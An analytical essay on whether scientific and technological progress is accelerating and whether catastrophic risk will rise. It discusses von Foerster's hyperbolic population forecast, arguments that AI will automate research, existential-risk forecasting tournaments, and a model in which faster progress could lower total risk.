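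Part of that fall may come from bad records. In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that when a database has no references for a paper, it can't record later papers citing those references. Both $b$ and $c$ are then zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they account for these papers. In *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024), Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli also argued that because reference lists have grown longer, a later paper is more likely to cite both a work and its sources, whatever the work achieved.

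The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, and even if all of it is real, it is a decline in the average. Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total number of publications grew sharply. That number matters more than the average when the concern is rare and ruinous inventions, and it suggests a steady pace.

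### The forecast of infinite population

A much longer record does show acceleration, but in population rather than in science or technology. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues forecast that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They expected technology to keep people fed, and wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

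Von Foerster was partly joking, since the date was his 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to make a point about where such growth leads. The equation is still relevant because forecasts of runaway technology often have the same form.

In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that humans are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and grows by a higher percentage. In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to the population $N$, which gives

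$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^2 \qquad \text{and so} \qquad N = \frac{K}{t_0 - t}$$

where $a$ and $K$ are constants and $t_0$ is the date on which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. The version they fitted to the data differs only slightly, with the time remaining raised to the power 0.99.

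The 1960 paper's curve closely matched 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, with a typical error of about 7%. The paper also calculated that Napoleon could have used the figures available in his day to predict the same doomsday to within 30 years. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective essay in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), writes that after publication the curve predicted population better than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low.

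According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The percentage growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, but the population was large and young enough for the total to stay on or above the curve for another three decades. By 1993 the curve required growth of about 3% a year, and actual growth was about half that. The fitted formula gives some 18 billion people for late 2016 and 179 billion for late 2025, while DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the present population at around 8.3 billion.

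In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, says he thinks the equation fit for so long because it may have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge, which kept more people alive to produce still more. The rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children were dying, further falls in child mortality could add little to population growth, and biology limits how many children a woman can have. Surveys also show that people almost everywhere now want about two children. The global birth rate is slightly under half of what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK.

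The loop also began later than von Foerster believed. Yakovenko re-examined the claim in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially and very slowly, on a timescale of about 3,000 years, and entered the hyperbolic phase only around 1700. The law that seemed to cover two millennia therefore mostly describes the last few centuries. Extending the hyperbolic phase forward gives an infinite population in 2030. Extrapolating from the wrong period would have misled people in the past too. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

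A forecast of disaster can fail because people heed it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), a report from a conference held in Vienna on the day predicted for doomsday, gives the examples of acid rain and the ozone layer, where warnings led governments to curb pollution. That explanation does not fit population very well. Von Foerster wanted governments to hold down the birth rate, for instance by taxing large families heavily, but parents in most of the world chose smaller families without such a tax.

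The failure matters for technology because population growth was half of the loop. Scott Alexander argued in *1960* (2019) that more people had meant more inventors, and that the acceleration ended when better technology stopped producing more people. He added that AI might restart it, since a society that can buy artificial researchers no longer needs a rising birth rate. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that Birchenall thinks the current rate of progress in AI may be real and important without making endless acceleration inevitable. The lesson from 1960 is to look for the step in the loop that could fail, because the growth curve will not show the weakness until late.

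### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most detailed case that AI will restart the acceleration. They compare two growth rates to argue that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By one estimate, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Companies increase the computing power available for running AI models about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Multiplied together, these trends let AI models do about 25 times as much work each year. As an example of falling costs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that such models process) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost around four cents per million.

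MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort. They seem to be comparing annual percentage increases, 2,400% against 4%. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so measured by doubling time, AI effort grows roughly 80 times faster.

While AI does little research, its growth hardly affects the total. Suppose AI contributes a thousandth as much as all human researchers, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. It would contribute a fortieth as much as they do after one year, five-eighths as much after two, and more than 15 times as much after three. Early evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a world about to see explosive growth in research would look for a while like one where AI never contributes much.

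More effort does not produce progress in proportion. Easy discoveries run out, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. Economists represent both effects with a formula such as

$$g = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of technology, $R$ is research effort, $A$ is the level that technology has already reached, and $\theta$ is a constant. A value of $\lambda$ below 1 represents duplication. A positive $\beta$ means that progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, as Bloom and his colleagues found. With a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a rise in total research effort of 600-fold or more over the ten years, or about one doubling a year.

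Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that threshold. They assume that electricity shortages stop companies from enlarging their training runs and that the other trends slow. After AI effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They estimate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress at present rates.

The exponents for diminishing returns in this calculation can be quite wrong without changing its conclusion. If we set the formula above so that 4% growth in effort sustains today's pace, a ten million-fold rise in effort gives about 310 years of progress in a decade with no duplication ($\lambda = 1$), and about 220 with severe duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$).

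The argument depends most on an earlier step, which treats AI work as interchangeable with human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. But the 25-fold figure comes from hardware and from the price of reaching a given score on a test. A tenfold drop in the price of answering exam questions does not necessarily bring a tenfold drop in the price of deciding which experiment is worth a year's work. If AI can do only some of the tasks in a research project, extra copies of it can work only on those tasks, and the others will still have to wait for people.

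They think that within two decades AI will probably be able to do almost all of the thinking that research requires, and that this could happen well within one. They accept that test scores leave out much of a researcher's job, including choosing directions and working with other teams. The calculation shows what would follow once AI had reached that point, but it provides much less evidence about when that will happen.

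AI research could also speed itself up before it speeds up other sciences. AI systems could find better algorithms, which would make better AI systems, which would find still better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that this loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of artificial researchers doubled performance, but the second raised it by only half and the third by less, progress would speed up briefly and then slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that the loop keeps accelerating at roughly even, and their conservative scenario does not assume that it will.

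### What AI has done for research so far

The clearest evidence of acceleration is in what AI systems can do. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated it at a little over four months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Both estimates are shorter than seven months, so on this measure AI progress has sped up in the strict sense. But the tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and METR warns that its current set cannot reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

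AI companies have published figures on their own research, but nobody outside the companies has fully checked them. Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its model Claude produced over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system's agents four to eight hours.

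These are large changes within a few months, but their effect on the overall pace of work has been much smaller. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. This finding is more credible than the flattering ones because Anthropic sells AI and had just announced how much research its model leads, so it had little commercial reason to play down the effect.

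Simple arithmetic shows how both reports can be true. Suppose a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, and AI reduces the time for a fraction $f$ of the work to nothing. The project then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

If AI does a share $f$ of the work equal to 26%, the project speeds up by about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to multiply it by ten. Real projects are less tidy because some steps can run side by side and people have to supervise what AI leads. But the formula shows why the last few tasks that only people can do matter so much, and why the pace could rise suddenly if AI took those over too. Going from 80% to 90% would double the speed.

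In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original papers' writers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they fit the companies' own reports that AI writes most of the code while people set priorities and judge the value of the results.

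So far, the evidence supports the first part of the argument better than the second. AI systems are improving quickly and already do much of the routine work in AI research. But nobody has yet shown that this has made AI research as a whole several times faster, even though it should be the easiest field to speed up because its experiments run on computers.

### Slow experiments and slow adoption

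Other sciences need experiments and observations that take time. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many artificial researchers design it. Researchers also need laboratories, pilot plants and telescopes, which limits how much they can learn by thinking more. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits would slow progress, but give several reasons to think that a century of progress in a decade would still be more likely than not.

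They point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. Researchers could also learn more from each experiment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing it and analysing the data. In some fields, simulations could replace experiments, and researchers might be able to answer new questions with old data. They mention AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind system that researchers have used to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken millions of researcher-years with laboratory methods. Because experiments would be the scarce resource, companies would have strong reasons to pay for more of them, with people and later robots doing the manual work.

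One reason for hope about robots is that they might get cheaper as factories make more of them, as solar panels did. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that general-purpose robots were then about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person.

To allow for all these obstacles, they raise the required increase in research effort tenfold, from about 1,000 times to 10,000. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that. But the allowance assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. That may be true where one well-designed trial can replace ten clumsy ones, but not where the delay is in the thing being studied. If a tumour takes years to return, a million times more thought won't shorten the wait any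 more than a thousand times more would. A single multiplier can't show how much of science is like this, which is an empirical question.

Even if science and technology advanced by a century in a decade on average, some fields could advance by several centuries and others by a few years, so medicines could still lag behind weapons.

A finished invention still has to reach its users. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption can go only as fast as people learn new habits and organisations rewrite their rules. It is slowest where mistakes can kill, as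 in medicine, because users there have good reason to demand proof that a product is safe before they use it.

Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric one gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, rearranged the production line and retrained the workers. A hospital or a court that adopts AI has to reorganise its work in a similar way, even if it has a better model.

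This is good evidence against the idea that a leap in capability will transform the whole economy within months. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the companies that build the models are also their most eager users. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80% in little more than a year, and the change didn't require regulatory approval or rebuilt factories. If a feedback loop forms, it will form first in these companies, where adoption is fastest.

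Slow adoption also gives only limited protection against misuse. It slows the disruption of ordinary life, jobs, markets and governments, but a small group can misuse a new tool before hospitals and ministries adopt it. Defences such as a new vaccine or a secure computer system work well only after many people have them, so slow adoption delays their benefits.

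## Do forecasters expect the risk to rise?

The most careful forecasts so far imply that a global catastrophe will be more likely in a typical year of the 2030s and 2040s than it was in the 2020s, mainly because of AI and engineered viruses. Several also imply that the yearly risk will fall after 2050. But forecasters disagree about the size of the risk, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and some of the apparent rises are small enough to be noise.

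### The tournament of 2022

The main source of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on general long-run risks. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-founded the institute, had made superforecasters famous through research funded by US intelligence. He found that a small group of volunteers consistently predicted events better than their peers did. The questions were mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two.

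According to Clancy, who uses the results to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, participants first answered the questions alone. They then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could change their forecasts after each stage. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

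It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100 because nobody can check them until then. The organisers promised prizes for the most accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. People who understand others' reasoning may well be better judges of the question itself, but they can also score well by predicting a mistake that everyone shares. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

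In most of the questions, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The questions on pandemics used a lower threshold of more than 1%. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. It is narrower than existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. The median forecasts (half of the group gave a higher number and half a lower one) were as follows.

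| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |

The experts' figures are between two and eight times as high. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the arguments behind the difference. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Those who were more worried pointed to many possible means, from engineered viruses to attacks on supply chains, and argued that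 an AI system might need to succeed only once.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate moved neither side much in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave some mundane reasons: the work took longer than they had expected, replies came slowly, and a comment thread is a poor place to dig into a complicated disagreement. So the failure to agree does not show that each side had heard the other's best case and rejected it.

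The two groups were closer on how to spend money. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave the largest share to AI. Yet the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention, they ended up giving the most to nuclear risk. They probably thought AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk, so extra work on it would do more good even though an AI catastrophe was less likely.

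### From a forecast to a yearly rate

A forecast of 4% by 2100 and 1.5% by 2050 does not by itself mean that the risk is rising. The chance that something has happened by a given date can only grow as the date moves back, even if every year is equally dangerous. To see whether forecasters expect the years to become more dangerous, we have to work out the yearly rate between the dates. If $F_1$ is the chance that the event happens by one date, and $F_2$ the chance that it happens by another date $n$ years later, the average yearly rate in between is

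$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{1 - F_2}{1 - F_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

The experts gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people by the end of 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These forecasts imply that the average annual risk rises from about 0.15% over the first eight years or so to about 0.35% over the next 20, then falls to about 0.05% over the 50 years after 2050. Each rate is the chance of such a pandemic in a given year if none has happened before.

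Clancy made this calculation for pandemics and got the same results for the later periods. His figure for the experts' first period is 0.18%, which fits a count of seven years instead of eight. Applied to other medians from the tournament, the formula gives these yearly rates:

| Event | Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | Superforecasters | 0.031% | 0.063% | 0.051% |
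| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | Experts | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.050% |
| AI kills over 10% | Superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI kills over 10% | Experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% | Superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Any cause kills over 10% | Superforecasters | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Natural causes kill over 10% | Superforecasters | 0.00033% | 0.00062% | 0.00070% |

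For AI, the rate rises more than fivefold on the experts' figures and almost thirtyfold on the superforecasters'. For nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, it barely changes before 2050. This is roughly what we would expect if new technologies bring new dangers while old dangers persist. After 2050 most of the rates fall, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts, though they stay well above zero. But the superforecasters' rate for extinction from any cause rises about twelvefold, from 0.0013% a year before 2031 to 0.015% a year between then and 2050, and stays near that level for the rest of the century.

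For pathogens, almost the whole disagreement between the two groups concerns the years before 2050. After that their rates are practically the same.

Clancy calls these numbers weak evidence. He points out that most of the changes in the pandemic rates are much smaller than the spread of opinion among forecasters, and that only 14 of the experts worked on biosecurity.

The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much noise there is. It covers causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, and there is no obvious reason for these to become more dangerous within a few decades, yet the superforecasters' rate for them roughly doubles. (Their figures for natural extinction, though, imply an almost constant rate.) A doubling in this table, such as the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens, may therefore mean very little. The increases for AI are too large to dismiss in this way.

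Subtracting one median from another can also misstate how much risk forecasters expect between two dates. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a disaster by 2050 at 1%, 8% and 9%, and the chance by 2100 at 9%, 20% and 10%, respectively. The median rises by only two percentage points, from 8% to 10%, but the individual forecasts rise by 8, 12 and 1 points, so the median increase is 8 points. Without each person's forecasts, it is impossible to tell how much this distorts the rates calculated from the published medians.

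Even a single forecaster's rate can fall without her expecting the world to become safer. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that lethal viruses will turn out to be easy to make. If they are, she is sure someone will release one by 2050, and if they aren't, she thinks nobody ever will. She would forecast a 10% risk by 2050 and the same 10% by 2100, so her implied rate after 2050 would be zero. It falls because she thinks people will know by 2050 whether such viruses are easy to make, not because she expects better vaccines or policing. Reasoning like hers could explain some of the steep fall in the experts' rate for pathogens.

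### What the first answers showed

The organisers have begun to compare the short-range forecasts with events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of 172 questions now have answers (the institute seems to count each date as a separate question here). Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold that early, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about written tests for language models, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

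Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. People who worry that defences against global dangers will come too late would predict both kinds of error, but a few cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

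Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but their individual forecasts did not beat simply assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to quote medians despite the problems with subtracting them.

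The institute has so far found practically no correlation between how accurate people's short-range forecasts were and how much risk they saw by 2100. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The lack of correlation is less surprising given that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. When people make the same short-range forecasts, the results can't show whose long-range forecasts are right.

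Hadshar's figures suggest that the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress, would have given a higher risk of extinction if they had expected faster progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while their tournament forecasts for extinction from AI, which did not assume this, had a median of 0.225%. For the experts who answered, the figures were 6% and 2%, so faster progress should have made both groups more worried. Even when both assumed the same technology by the same date, the experts' figure was six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do and not about when it will come.

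### Estimates before and since

The best-known estimate, from Ord's *The Precipice*, predates the tournament and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. Ord gave unaligned AI about 10%, engineered pathogens 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% and natural causes 0.01%. His total is nearly 17 times the superforecasters' 1%, but his definition is broader and his period 20 years longer, so not all of the difference is disagreement. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. This is roughly true for nuclear and natural risk, but Ord's estimate for AI is about 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs.

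In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for the near-term questions that would change their minds most. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This gap of more than 160 times shows how far apart informed people can be, but it is weak evidence of how opinion is spread in general, because the institute chose these people for their disagreement.

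The institute's regular panel of AI experts provides more direct evidence on the effect of speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

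| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters still put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. If speed only brought the same dangers forward, the risks in the two rows would move closer together as the slow world caught up. Many forecasters, worried or not, gave the reason that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Even so, some of them thought a catastrophe of this size unlikely, because smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. The median expert does expect such a warning, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

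The comparison has two weaknesses. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is in 2030, so an expert who doubts that the slow scenario would reach the fast scenario's level of AI this century is comparing two levels of technology as much as two speeds. Rapid progress might also coincide with other dangers, such as an arms race between states, that would raise the risk at any pace. Still, this is the clearest evidence that experts link speed to danger, because they answered a direct question about it.

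The panel's answers do not show that experts have become more pessimistic since 2022. The AI experts in the tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, a little above the panel's figure for rapid progress. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks put the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 at 5%, compared with 3% among the tournament's AI experts. Different people gave these estimates, some of them under different conditions, so the figures can't show a trend in either direction.

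For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a far lower threshold than 1% of humanity. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

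A written test doesn't directly measure laboratory work, however, and the later trial with novices in Boston found only modest and uncertain benefits from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after they saw the trial's results. They said they would think such an outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. This hardly happened in the tournament, so a shared experiment may persuade people better than months of argument.

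In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report on global threats to health. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) says that, in the report, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. These are the tournament's figures from 2022, with 0.38% rounded up, so they are not new evidence. They also cover more than the commission's category, the malicious use of AI, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in any way.

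The commission itself studied a different kind of harm. It looked for threats that would each take at least a billion years of healthy life between now and 2100, and found 17. The list includes both obesity and nuclear war. COVID-19 would not qualify, at about 500 million years. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Only two of the 17 threats, nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, carry what its co-chair Natalia Kanem called a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century.

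Some people inside the AI industry give much higher numbers. According to Anderson, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These people know the technology well, but they aren't a representative sample, and reporters are more likely to repeat frightening numbers.

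### Do such probabilities mean anything?

A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain can look back at hundreds of similar days and check whether it rained on about 30% of them. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, so critics conclude that a figure such as 0.38% has no sound basis and that its decimal places make it look more precise than it is.

Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which group was right either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it survives, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, who gave survival a 99% chance, compared with the experts' 94%. The ratio of those chances is about 1.05, so someone who had thought both groups equally likely to be right would end up only 51% confident in the superforecasters.

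How a question is asked can also change the answer enormously. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that when the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it would be smaller among experts, who mostly held considered views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter, and the organisers had not tested it on either group.

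Who takes part may also affect the forecasts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to spend months on a tournament about it. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post about wanting a reliable combined forecast and doubting that one exists, raises a similar concern. It puts more trust in Ord's estimates than in any survey or forecasting platform, and gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while warning that this number is poorly thought out. By contrast, Hadshar's collection of estimates includes a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by 2120.

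Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this may not be a good reason to trust superforecasters more. Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may already know what their friends think.

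Defenders of such forecasts reply that people have to act on some estimate, even if they never state it. A government that spends nothing on preventing engineered pandemics is behaving as if the risk were close to zero or nothing could be done about it, and it has no better statistics than the forecasters. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring a risk assessment, and RAND (2024) summarised what was known about six threats and hazards, including AI and asteroids, to meet that requirement. Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the best available, though not necessarily correct, and thinks anyone who rejects them should explain what to use instead.

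That is a good argument for writing the numbers down, since a stated estimate is easier to criticise than a hidden one, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate. Even the best available estimate may be bad, so when a decision depends on whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%, the honest approach is to work out the decision for both figures.

Researchers can also test parts of the reasoning without waiting for a catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed new kinds of forecasting tournament, meant to keep people accountable for short-range accuracy while extending the method to longer-range questions. The tournament's next group of questions, including some on AI and pandemics, will have answers in 2030. These answers may show that one side's picture of the world is wrong, though they will not reveal the chance of extinction.

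Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all consider man-made dangers far greater than natural ones. Both of the tournament's groups also gave forecasts for AI that imply a steep rise in yearly risk before the middle of the century. They all know much the same arguments, so they could share the same mistakes. Their agreement still supports the claim that informed people expect new technology to bring more danger in the coming decades, but it gives much less support to any particular percentage.

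In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting is not a forecast, because it doesn't give an event, a date or a probability that people could later compare with what happened, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Nobody can convert a setting into a hazard rate either, so the change from 17 minutes in 1991 to 85 seconds doesn't mean that the world is now 12 times as dangerous.

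## Could faster progress lower the total risk?

Faster progress could lower the total risk if most of the danger comes from living with dangerous technologies, not from inventing them, and if laws and defences speed up too. Forecasters expect the yearly risk to rise towards the middle of the century, but the total risk also depends on how many dangerous years there are. Faster progress might reduce the number of those years enough to lower the total risk, even if it made each year more dangerous.

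### Less time at each dangerous level

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, presents the fullest version of this argument as an economic model. In the model's simplest form, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Each level is a set of capabilities, which might include both engineering viruses and detecting new diseases quickly. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is cumulative risk, the area under the hazard curve.

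The obvious way to find that area is to add up the risk year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up level by level instead:

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\delta(A)$ is the hazard rate at technology level $A$, and $\dot A$ is the speed at which the world passes through that level. Dividing the hazard rate by the speed multiplies it by the time the world spends at that level, so doubling the speed halves what each level adds.

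Suppose a society faces a hazard rate of 0.5% a year for a century and then becomes safe. Its chance of surviving is about 61%. If it develops twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78%.

People living in the faster society might still think that speed was making things worse. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for one century, 0.5% a year for the next, and zero after that, the society has a 55% chance of surviving both periods, or 74% at double speed. But doubling the speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe within the first hundred years from just under 10% to 26%, because both dangerous periods now fall within that time. Concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out. In this model, the people who care most about the distant future should want to speed it up.

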